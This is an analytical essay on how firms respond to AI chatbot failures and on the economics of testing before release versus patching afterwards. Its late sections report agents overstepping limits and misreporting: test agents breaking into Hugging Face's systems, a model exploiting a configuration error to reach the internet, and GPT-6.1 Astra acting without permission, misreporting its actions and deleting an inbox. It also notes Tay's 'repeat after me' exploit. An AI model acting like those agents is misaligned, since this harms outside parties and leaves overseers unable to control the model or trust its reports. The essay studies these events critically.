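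Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed a copy of the database downloaded in March 2025, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted every incident by who was harmed, whether the developer and deployer were known, and whether these were the same organisation. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response, which they define as a public, official response from someone allegedly responsible for the system. Richards and colleagues read all 638 reports about the 48 incidents with at least one such tag. They then grouped similar incidents and compared those that received a response with those that did not.

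Only five of the tagged reports met the editors' definition, including Peter Lee's blog post about Tay and Google's statement about Gemini's pictures of people. The paper gives the total inconsistently, as 163 in some places and 64 in another. The larger number is probably right, because it matches the paper's statement that 97% of the reports fell short.

Some of the others contained statements that firms gave when journalists or regulators asked, often blaming a user or another company. The rest described what victims, parents, politicians and other people had done. DPD's comment to the press would presumably count as a statement made on request, although the company had disabled the feature at once. The definition also excludes silent repairs, because it requires an acknowledgement. The study therefore found few official public responses, but it did not count every way that firms responded.

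Richards and colleagues did not find that firms respond more often when everybody knows they are responsible. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. That is about 16 of the 48 incidents, compared with about 22 expected from the overall share, and a difference of six could easily be chance.

Incidents with an unknown developer or deployer were more likely to have tagged responses, making up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with responses. About 80% of them involved deepfakes, realistic AI-generated images, videos or recordings. In one, the tagged responses to fake nude pictures of pupils at a New Jersey school came from parents, the school, politicians and others. Such reactions show that people demanded action, but not that the unknown culprits were held to account. The study better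 supports the narrower conclusion that being identifiable was not enough to make an organisation answer in any detail.

Who is harmed may matter more. The study found seven incidents in which an organisation responded after a system it had both developed and deployed harmed users. In three of them, legislators or existing laws forced the response. In the other four, the organisation mostly did little, such as acknowledging the problem or temporarily disabling a feature. When a Microsoft system harmed another organisation, however, Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month. One would expect this difference if H influences the response, since regulators and companies can usually cost a firm more than scattered users can. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it rests on very few incidents.

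The study also found no responses from large technology companies when other businesses had deployed their language models. A developer in that position can leave the deployer to answer critics. The study found only one response from a government deployer, covering two incidents. The Detroit police announced more safeguards for facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but continued to praise the technology.

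### Denial and other reactions in the news

Popchanovska and colleagues looked for reactions in the text of news articles instead of relying on the editors' tags. They combined articles from the AI Incident Database with two similar collections, one run by the OECD. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted the actions mentioned in each article and drafted categories for them. The researchers compared these drafts with an existing classification from MIT and added the categories it lacked. The model then gave each article up to five labels.

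One of the four new categories, "avoidance and denial", is close to a defence. It covers organisations that formally reject responsibility or deny that any harm occurred, and that rely on legal or policy arguments instead of changing the system. Another new category, "corrective and restrictive actions", includes taking a service offline, removing a feature and blocking certain kinds of question. It combines withdrawals with some patches, so its size cannot show which is more common.

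About 40% of the labels belonged to subcategories that the researchers had added. The MIT classification came from 13 published frameworks for managing AI risks. Such frameworks recommend what organisations should do, and few would recommend denying responsibility, which may be why the classification had no category for it.

The researchers checked 300 of the classified texts by hand. They counted a label as correct if they agreed on it among themselves, so the check depended on their judgement. When they changed the model's instructions, each category's share of the labels changed by only 1% to 3%. This shows that the model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistake every time.

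The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an AI-written summary, mistakenly says that the incident prompted DPD to "investigate the malfunction". The company's quoted statement mentions disabling and updating the feature, but no investigation. Popchanovska and colleagues worked from the articles, not these summaries, but if their model made a similar mistake, it would have added the label "incident investigation" to a firm that had not announced one.

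Their study also counts articles rather than incidents. A single incident in the AI Incident Database can have as many as 58 reports, and the three collections probably overlap. A few notorious failures could therefore account for a large share of the labels.

### What press coverage leaves out

Both studies depend on what journalists noticed. Reporters prefer surprising or controversial stories, and a withdrawn chatbot is easier to notice than an edited system prompt. Suppose that firms quietly patch 80 of 100 faulty chatbots, withdraw ten and publicly defend ten. If the press reports 10% of the patches and 80% of the withdrawals and defenses, it will cover eight of each. Patches would then seem to be a third of all responses, although they were four-fifths.

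The AI Incident Database's reports are also almost all in English, and a small group of editors submitted many of them. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of publicity, so researchers can't use it to test whether firms act faster when an incident gets more attention.

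Researchers can also repeat the press's guesses about motive. Popchanovska and colleagues write that Air Canada suspended its chatbot to reduce further risks, although the airline's reason is unknown.

Better reporting would not settle every question about an incident. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues note that even the firm may be unable to recover some facts, for example because it kept incomplete logs or a customer had modified the system. They also note that blaming an AI system for a harm means judging what would have happened without it. Editors and researchers can reasonably disagree about that.

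Neither study measured how often a failure recurred after each kind of response, so neither provides realistic values for q or r. Firms are better able to estimate these values because they receive complaints and bug reports that never reach the press. But McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a plaintiff's lawyer may obtain a written record of harms. He recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the legal risk. This could make chatbots safer, but outsiders would still not know what a firm expected each response to cost.

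## Does being able to patch later reduce testing before release?

A firm that expects little harm from a public failure has little reason to prevent one. If its engineers can repair a chatbot overnight, it may release the chatbot with faults that another month of testing would have found. Economists analyzed a version of this trade-off for ordinary software about twenty years ago, and they did not simply conclude that firms test too little.

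### When to stop testing

Suppose a firm tests a chatbot for t weeks before release. Each week costs it c, which includes the testers' pay, repairs and the income it loses by waiting. With no testing, the chance of a serious public failure would be p₀. After t weeks the chance is p₀ × e^(−kt), where e is about 2.718 and k measures how effective the testing is. A failure would cost the firm L. Its expected cost is therefore:

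c × t + p₀ × e^(−kt) × L

The exponential term means that each week of testing removes the same share of the remaining risk, about 9.5% if k is 0.1. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, similarly assume that testers of ordinary software find bugs at a rate proportional to the number still in the code.

Another week of testing costs c and lowers the expected loss by roughly k × p₀ × e^(−kt) × L. The firm should continue until these two amounts are equal, which happens after:

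t* = (1/k) × ln(k × p₀ × L ÷ c)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If k × p₀ × L is no larger than c, even the first week of testing costs more than it saves, and a firm that considers only its own costs will not test.

If a failure would cost a hypothetical firm with p₀ = 0.5, k = 0.1 and c = $0.1 million a total of $10 million, the firm tests for about 16 weeks, which leaves a 10% chance of failure. If a cheap patch would limit the loss to $3 million, the firm tests for only about 4 weeks, which leaves a 33% chance. If the patch would cut the loss to $2 million or less, the firm skips testing.

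The firm's expected loss from failure is $1 million with or without the patch, because it accepts more frequent failures when each one costs less. It gains $1.2 million because it pays for 12 fewer weeks of testing.

The answer also depends on how good the testers are. If they removed only about 2% of the remaining risk each week, testing would not be worth its cost even with $10 million at stake. A car dealer with nobody trained to test a language model may be in this position, and would then do better to rely on the vendor's tests or go without a chatbot. The formula does not include the option of going without one.

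### When less testing is efficient

So far L has covered only the firm's own losses. Suppose a failure would also cost other people $20 million, for a total of $30 million. The best length of testing, given that total, is about 27 weeks, which leaves a 3% chance of failure. A firm that pays only its own $10 million stops 11 weeks too early, even if it cannot patch anything after release.

Whether a patch makes matters better or worse for other people depends on whose losses it reduces:

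| Situation | Firm's loss from a failure | Harm to others from a failure | Testing the firm chooses | Expected harm to others | Testing that is best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | $10 million | $20 million | 16 weeks | $2.0 million | 27 weeks |
| Patch cuts everyone's losses by 70% | $3 million | $6 million | 4 weeks | $2.0 million | 15 weeks |
| Patch cuts only the firm's loss | $3 million | $20 million | 4 weeks | $6.7 million | 24 weeks |

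When the patch cuts everyone's losses from a failure by 70%, failures become more than three times as likely. Other people are no worse off, because each failure does less than a third as much harm. The total cost of testing and failures falls from $4.6 million to $3.4 million. Some reduction in testing is therefore efficient, although the firm still stops testing 11 weeks too early. When the patch reduces only the firm's loss, the total cost rises from $4.6 million to $8.1 million, and other people bear the whole increase.

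OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update changed the answers all users received, so it was closer to a patch that helps everyone. If New York City mainly corrected the chatbot answers that reporters had published, its fixes reduced the city's embarrassment more than the danger to workers and tenants.

### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, *Management Science*, 2006) studies the same choice for ordinary software. In its model, a firm decides how early to release a product with bugs and how much to invest in fixing it later. According to August and Niculescu, total sales depend on both the release time and the amount of patching.

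The main result follows from the fact that a firm pays to develop a patch once and can then copy it for almost nothing. A $1 million patch costs $10 per user if 100,000 people use the program, but one cent per user if 100 million do. The larger the market, the more profitable it is to release early with more bugs and patch later. Market size has no such effect on the quality of physical goods. At comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods, but invests more in support afterwards.

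A hosted chatbot fits this description even better than the software of 2006, since one change on a server reaches every user. The model therefore suggests that the developers with the most users, whose failures reach the most people, have the strongest reason to rely on patches.

But *Sell First, Fix Later* also concludes that the monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably partly because users benefit from getting a useful program sooner, and the firm collects only part of that benefit. Suppose each week of delay costs the invented firm's users $0.2 million, on top of the $0.1 million it costs the firm. With $30 million of total harm at stake, the best testing time for everyone falls from 27 weeks to 16, which is also what the firm would choose in its own interest. If users lost even more by waiting, the firm would test for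 too long.

Harm to others therefore doesn't by itself prove that a firm tests too little. The answer also depends on what people lose while they wait for the release, which varies widely between chatbots. New York's business owners could have read the city's web pages while officials tested MyCity for another six months. Someone who relies on a chatbot to write in a foreign language might have no good alternative.

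It also matters who suffers from the bugs. People who buy faulty software can pay less for the next version or switch to another supplier. A waiter whose employer keeps the tips because a chatbot advised it has no such influence, because the waiter is not the chatbot's customer.

*Patching the Cloud* extends the analysis to vendors that run software for their customers, as chatbot developers do. Such a vendor bears a larger share of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the program themselves. In the simple formula a larger L means more testing, but *Patching the Cloud* finds that the hosting vendor does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them later. The number it leaves unfixed may still be lower than the efficient number. The simple formula cannot reproduce these results because it does not let the firm choose how many defects to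 fix after release.

### Evidence from ordinary software

These are mathematical models, so they show what a profit-seeking firm would do under certain assumptions. Research on real software projects has found mixed results when firms release sooner.

*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* examined the Firefox browser, whose developer, Mozilla, moved to much shorter release cycles in 2011. Users did not experience significantly more bugs after each release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but Firefox crashed sooner after people started using it. A shorter cycle puts fewer changes into each release, which leaves less to test. The study therefore doesn't show that a firm can safely cut the testing of a large change, such as a new model.

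Firms have often justified early testing with the belief that a fault takes more work to fix the longer it stays in a program. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for this effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence of it. If the same holds for chatbots, fixing a fault after release takes engineers little extra work. But the study measured engineers' effort, and a fault in a released chatbot can hurt people until someone fixes it.

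*Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017), another study of Firefox, warns that urgent patches upset the balance between new features and quality and can cause further failures. It cites research on 50 popular computer games, which found that games with rapid releases had a higher proportion of urgent patches. A firm that tests less because it trusts its patches may therefore need more of them, and may have overestimated how much they reduce L.

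### Harm that the firm does not pay for

The standard economic remedy is to make the firm pay for the harm it causes to others. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) starts from a more general version of the testing formula, in which someone chooses how much to spend on care, and spending more makes an accident less likely. People who do not have to pay for the harm spend too little on care, because they weigh its cost only against their own losses.

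Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. The invented firm would then bear the cost of harm to others as well as its own costs, so it would test for 27 weeks. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts require 27 weeks of testing, the firm will test for that long to avoid paying.

The negligence rule works less well when courts cannot observe how much care a firm takes. A judge can check how many weeks the firm spent testing, but not easily how imaginative its red team was. The rule also gives a careful firm too little reason to limit how many chatbots it releases, because the firm does not pay for the failures that still occur. In the example, each chatbot would still cause about $1 million of expected harm after 27 weeks of testing.

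Liability gives a firm less reason to test if the firm can't pay the full damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were for $30,000. By the same logic, a start-up with $3 million facing $30 million in claims would test for about 4 weeks, as if it had a cheap patch. Character Technologies, whose revenue did not cover its computing costs, may have had a similarly weak incentive to test.

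Liability insurance solves the problem only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charge accordingly. Otherwise the firm has less reason to be careful once it is insured. An insurer could easily confirm that a building has sprinklers, but would find it much harder to judge whether a developer has tested a model well.

Kim (2007), in *Essays on Software Market*, is more sceptical about liability. In Kim's model of a software monopoly, liability guarantees neither better security nor a larger total benefit. The outcome depends on how cheaply the vendor can improve security, how aware customers are of it and how much they will pay for it. However, the monopolist does raise quality when the government makes it bear a certain level of risk, and this works better when spending on security is cost-effective.

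Kim and Shavell disagree partly because they consider different victims. In Kim's model the losses fall on customers, who can factor the risk into what they pay. Shavell's basic model assumes the injurer and victim are strangers. Chatbots can harm both kinds of victim. Jake Moffatt was Air Canada's customer, whereas New York's tenants had no dealings with the city's chatbot.

*The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011) compares liability with patching. Whether liability works depends on how losses vary between customers. Patching can improve security and leave society better off however those losses vary, provided that customers can apply patches cheaply or the vendor can develop them cheaply. Users of a hosted chatbot don't have to apply patches themselves, so the condition about customers is easy to meet.

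### The race to launch

Competition changes the firm's choice mainly through c, the weekly cost of testing and delay. If a rival is about to launch, the firm may lose customers and publicity as well as income with each week of delay. Suppose c doubles to $0.2 million. The invented firm with $10 million at stake then tests for about 9 weeks instead of 16, and its remaining chance of failure doubles to 20%. If it also has the patch that limits its loss to $3 million, it does no testing and releases the chatbot with a 50% chance of failure.

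Rivalry and easy patching reinforce each other. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in a working paper also called *Sell First, Fix Later*, reached a similar result for two competing software firms. In their model, the firm with the more valuable product always releases it earlier than a monopolist would. The product has more bugs at first, but customers receive more patches afterwards. The monopolist releases its software later than is best for society, so releasing somewhat earlier may be beneficial.

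Competition can also increase L, because unhappy users can switch to a rival, and this gives a firm more reason to test. Once a rival has launched, a firm can no longer be first, so it may lose less by testing for another week than it would have before. A close race to launch first is therefore more likely to shorten testing than competition in general is.

### Learning from users

Those who favour earlier release argue that some failures appear only when many people use a chatbot. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a firm that tries 10,000 random conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to try about 300,000 for a 95% chance. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the fault would occur about 5,000 times in the first week. Skilled testers look for faults deliberately, which works better than trying random conversations, but only for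 faults they have thought of.

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, also point out that testing cannot reproduce everything that real users and attackers will try. August and Niculescu write that testers often cannot reproduce an error even with the user's exact input, because the cause lies in the user's own system. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who in 2002 credited automatic error reports with helping to fix 29% of errors involving Windows XP in its first major update.

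If users find faults faster than employees do, an earlier release may reduce the total number of failures. Gal-Or and colleagues describe a 2012 model by Jiang and colleagues in which a firm keeps testing after release. The firm launches sooner and with more bugs, but users encounter fewer failures over the product's lifetime. Because the firm has to keep testing, the result supports testing at a different time rather than testing less.

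August and Niculescu show that a firm may do better to delay its launch even when users report more bugs, for example if its development process is immature and handling reports is expensive compared with losing goodwill. If it launched early, it would pay to process many reports about bugs it could have removed beforehand.

A chatbot's worst errors are also harder for users to report than a crash. When a browser crashes, the user notices and the program can send a report automatically. A business owner who doesn't know that a chatbot's legal advice is wrong has no reason to complain, and few of MyCity's users rated its replies. User feedback can also mislead developers. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used in training probably helped make GPT-4o more flattering.

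Bug bounties encourage outsiders to search more systematically. In a model by Gal-Or and colleagues, bounties make a friendly researcher more likely to find a serious security flaw before a criminal does. They also reduce the value of delaying release further, so the firm launches earlier. But the researchers warn that this holds in practice only if the firm can check reports and deploy fixes promptly, and they recommend using bounties in addition to internal testing. A bounty that produces only automated replies, as Anthropic's reportedly did for Claude Opus 4.6, does not justify an earlier launch.

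### Releasing in stages

A gradual release can keep much of the benefit of public use while exposing fewer people to faults. August and Niculescu assume that the goodwill a firm loses at any moment is proportional to both the number of bugs and the number of users. A bug found while few people have the product therefore loses the firm less goodwill. If the imaginary chatbot went to 5% of its 500 million users, the one-in-100,000 fault would still occur about 250 times a week, often enough for someone to notice it if its effects are visible. Delaying release to the other 95% would spare about 4,750 people a week.

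The formula supports starting with a limited release. Suppose limiting the release cuts the total harm of a failure from $30 million to $1.5 million. Private testing only becomes worthwhile in the example at $2 million, so even a firm that counted everyone's losses would start the limited release immediately. It would then have to decide separately when the chatbot was ready for everyone.

Limiting the number of users helps less if a few of them can cause most of the harm. Tay's abusers needed only one shared command to fill a public feed, so a cap on users would have helped little if it had admitted a few of them.

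*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) applies game theory to the gradual release of AI models that can find security flaws. Attackers and defenders could both use such a model, so the developer can give defenders a head start. In the simulation, a head start of 24 rounds gives better results than immediate public release or keeping the model private, and it reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. When the assumptions are varied, a head start of some length is still the best choice in 80% to 95% of runs.

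Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mozilla reportedly used the model to find and fix 271 weaknesses in Firefox before the model's public release. The partners were looking for faults in their own software rather than in the model's behaviour. This kind of early access makes software less vulnerable to a model, but it doesn't necessarily show whether the model will insult people or invent policies.

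### Consent and harm that cannot be undone

One objection to learning through release is that most users have not agreed to be testers. Unlike the people on Bing's waiting list, visitors to an airline's website are looking for information, and few would expect to be part of an experiment. If the chatbot is labelled "beta", they can see that it may be wrong, but not which answers to distrust.

A user who accepts the risk of using a chatbot cannot accept it for someone else. The women whose pictures Grok altered at users' request had not agreed to anything. A firm can recruit volunteers to try a chatbot that gives bad advice about their own affairs, but such a trial is much harder to justify when the people likely to be harmed are not taking part.

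A patch also can't undo permanent harm. Suppose $15 million of the $20 million in harm to others occurs before anyone notices the fault. Even an instant patch then prevents only the other $5 million. If the same patch limits the firm's own loss to $3 million, the firm still tests for 4 weeks, although 22 would be best overall. The families suing OpenAI over suicides allege this kind of harm.

Delay can cause permanent harm too. A chatbot that persuades some people to seek urgent medical help might save lives that would be lost during another six months of testing. This is a reason to test the most dangerous uses before release and learn about milder faults after it. For example, a developer could release a chatbot that sometimes misstates train times, but prevent it from discussing drug doses until testers are satisfied.

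### How each response changes the stakes

L is the loss a firm expects if it chooses its cheapest response, so a cheap withdrawal can reduce testing just as a cheap patch can. Easy patching probably affects testing most where withdrawal would be most expensive, as it would be for ChatGPT.

Withdrawals and effective patches also protect other people from further harm, but a disclaimer that leads a court or the public to blame users lowers only the firm's L. If firms expect this defence to work, the result resembles the last row of the table, in which the firm tests for 4 weeks and others bear the full harm.

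A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw or patch copies that people have already downloaded, so the theory predicts that it will test for longer before release. But it may also pay for less of the harm, because other organisations run those copies. If the second effect is larger, it could test less than the developer of a hosted model.

Candour about faults can also change L. Testers often raise vague concerns, and a firm cannot delay a release for all of them. If one later proves right, the record makes the firm look worse than if nobody had checked. OpenAI took this risk when it published its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

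Suppose an extra check would reduce the chance of a failure from 20% to 15%. If a failure still occurred, the written warnings from the check would raise the firm's loss from $10 million to $15 million. The check would therefore raise the firm's expected loss from $2 million to $2.25 million, so the firm would be better off skipping it, even though it would prevent a quarter of the failures.

Publicity can still be useful once a fault is known. Gal-Or and colleagues cite 2010 research showing that software vendors released patches faster after someone disclosed a flaw publicly. The danger is treating a firm that searched and reported what it found more harshly than one that never searched. If the firm in the example also faced a $15 million loss for failing to look, skipping the check would leave it with an expected loss of $3 million. The check would then save it $0.75 million, minus the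 cost of the check.

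## What had firms tested before these failures, and what changed afterwards?

Economic models predict that a firm will test a chatbot less if it can repair it cheaply after release. Outsiders can't check this directly, because companies don't publish what they expected a failure to cost or how long they would otherwise have tested. But Microsoft and OpenAI have described some of the testing they did before their best-known failures. Both did a good deal of it, mostly for faults other than the ones that caused those failures.

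### Tay and Microsoft's red team

In his apology for Tay, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database, Peter Lee wrote that Microsoft had added "a lot of filtering" and run studies with diverse groups of users. It had also stress-tested the bot under various conditions to make talking to it a positive experience. Once the team felt comfortable with the results, it chose Twitter so that Tay could interact with many more people and improve.

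Studies like these show whether well-meaning people enjoy a chatbot. Few participants would have had reason to look for a hidden command that made it repeat slurs. Microsoft's testers may also have tried hostile messages, but if they did, they missed "repeat after me", which a 4chan user found in an afternoon.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later called Tay a catalysing event for the company. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, quotes him as saying that Microsoft "had to go solve all of these problems" to avoid similar mistakes. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, two years after Tay, but it gives a more general reason for doing so, which is that AI systems had become more prevalent.

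The early work of Microsoft's AI red team does not look much like a response to Tay. CSO's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) dates the team to 2019 and says it attacked machine learning systems the same way security teams attacked everything else. That is very different from checking whether a chatbot will praise Hitler. The founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, told CSO that the team's tool "broke" when GPT-4 arrived. Microsoft says the risks of generative AI, such as biased or inaccurate results, led the team to take a broader approach. By January 2025, the team had published lessons from testing 100 generative AI products (Microsoft, 2025).

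Managers may have decided they needed such a team because of Tay, while what the team tested depended on newer models. But the main evidence for Tay's influence is Scott's remark, made seven years later, in the month Microsoft launched another chatbot.

### Bing's trials in India

Microsoft tested an early version of Bing's chatbot on the public long before the launch. A spokesperson said the company began testing the feature, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020, using earlier models. On November 23, 2022, eleven weeks before Microsoft announced the new Bing, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on the company's support forum that Sydney had become rude. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it allegedly replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they closely resemble those testers received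 in February 2023.

After talking with Kevin Roose about Bing's strange replies, Scott said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had already let people use the chatbot outside the lab, and at least one user had apparently found the fault and reported it.

It is less clear what Microsoft did with the complaint. Bloomberg (2023) reported that the company had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive replies dating back to November. If so, Microsoft knew of the problem and launched before solving it. The company itself said only that insights from the earlier tests had "helped to inform" the new Bing. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who drew attention to the forum post, thought the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. A gradual release reduces harm only if users' reports reach someone who can delay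 the next stage.

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and had used them for several models, including GPT-4. But the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, citing a New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had after the investigation appeared. Both accounts could be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 only after the Indian test had begun. Gupta's rude replies may have come from GPT-4 or an older model.

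### The tests that GPT-4o passed

OpenAI has given the fullest account of any of these firms. Before releasing the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it tested the model with sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to it in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of people using the existing version.

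OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a release. According to the company, these mostly tested for harm malicious users might do with the model, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI measured invented facts and deception mainly to track its progress. It had no launch test for flattery, though employees had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

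The expert testers did not identify flattery as the problem either. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Managers based their decision on the good numbers rather than the testers' vague unease.

More weeks of the same testing would probably have removed almost none of the remaining risk. The A/B test measured whether users liked the update, and people often like flattery, so a larger test would have made the firm more confident in the wrong conclusion.

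After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and consider letting volunteers try some updates early. It said it would treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and A/B test results were good. It also promised to announce small updates in advance and explain their known limitations.

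In the same post, OpenAI wrote that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use, but that it would "keep moving quickly to fix issues". It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. This is close to the behaviour the economic models predict, but it does not show that anyone approved the April update because a rollback would be easy.

Three months after promising to communicate better about model updates, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. This arguably broke the spirit of the promise, although the promise didn't cover removing models. Evidence on the launch rules is indirect. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, that it had introduced "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Alignment here means that a model does what its makers and users intend. This check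 comes earlier than the one OpenAI promised in 2025, because it can stop a model before even employees use it.

### What xAI promised

After Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025, xAI promised to review changes to the system prompt before they took effect. It also promised to publish the prompts and monitor Grok's answers around the clock, but those measures could only help once a change was live.

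The review did not prevent the July posts praising Hitler. Either nobody properly reviewed the new line about politically incorrect claims, or the reviewers thought it was safe. If the fault lay mainly in the software around the model, as xAI said, then a review of prompts meant to prevent a repeat of May's failure might not have covered this different fault.

Insufficient testing is a weaker explanation for the sexualised pictures of January 2026. Anyone checking the image feature could have found the fault by entering the kind of request that users did. xAI either did not try this or released the feature knowing what it could do. If it knew, longer testing would have made no difference.

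### When the tests did the damage

In the summer of 2026, several AI models caused trouble before their release. They were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by operating software themselves. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions during similar tests.

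After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and held back its largest planned training run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had previously mainly monitored employees' use of the models and the training runs it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model could use software tools. It now required monitoring whenever its more capable models were trained or tested with such tools. It estimated that this took extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work being monitored.

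The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also wrote that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the version its customers used was better protected than the one in its laboratory.

Anthropic paused some of its training too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It also suspended hacking tests run by outside groups and, briefly, its own. By early September it had resumed most of the training.

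So for a while, Anthropic responded to a failure by testing less. The simple formula doesn't account for this, because it includes only failures after release. If a model can attack other people's computers, another week of testing can itself harm people outside the firm, so the firm must first make the test safe.

OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The new barriers had left a gap, but the wider monitoring caught the model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company investigated and dealt with the gap before resuming.

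### A model OpenAI did not release

The clearest case of a developer acting on its tests came during that second pause. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. OpenAI confirmed this, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

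*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the task a user had authorised and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the Journal's description of a model that pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside services even when that might be unsafe. Pearl judged the model a faulty product rather than one that had gone rogue.

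The same model had improved in another respect by becoming less lazy. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, told the Journal that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and getting it to persist when it "hits friction". Some friction is deliberate, such as a request for permission, and a model trained to get past obstacles may learn to get past that too.

The cancelled model failed formal tests in 2026, whereas GPT-4o's formal results in 2025 looked good and the doubts came from people's impressions. Deception was one of the faults that OpenAI had promised to treat as grounds for blocking a launch, so the cancellation is good evidence that it kept that part of its promise. OpenAI had also made the harder promise to stop a launch if testers were uneasy even though the numbers were favourable, and the cancellation doesn't show whether it would do that.

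OpenAI could also hold the model back with relatively little disruption. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models, Sol and Luna, the week before, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Nobody had built work habits around GPT-6.1 Astra or grown attached to it, so its absence could not cause the kind of protest that followed the removal of GPT-4o.

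The theory also predicts that firms will be more cautious when a patch cannot undo the harm. OpenAI could stop ChatGPT's flattery within days, but some users may already have acted on its answers. An agent that works in someone's email or company accounts can do lasting damage in seconds. Pearl mentions one that deleted a researcher's entire inbox without permission.

### Other reasons for caution

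OpenAI's models had become much better at hacking. In August, the company slowed the release of its Astra model, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. That evidence would have called for extra precautions even without the incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had not been involved in the incident.

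Governments were also paying attention. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June, before OpenAI disclosed the incident, the Trump administration asked it to stagger the release of another model, GPT-5.6, and to have access approved customer by customer. TechSpot noted that the August announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down. New laws may have contributed too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document that matched its safety practices to California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose models, and said that some of its practices went further than the law required.

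Lawsuits fit the timing less well. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents on November 16, accusing it of deceptive safety claims. That was seven weeks after the cancellation and three months after the first pause. But OpenAI may have expected a lawsuit, since the state had already been investigating. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) says that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations. The families' lawsuits over ChatGPT were older, but they concern emotional conversations with users, not agents that exceed their instructions.

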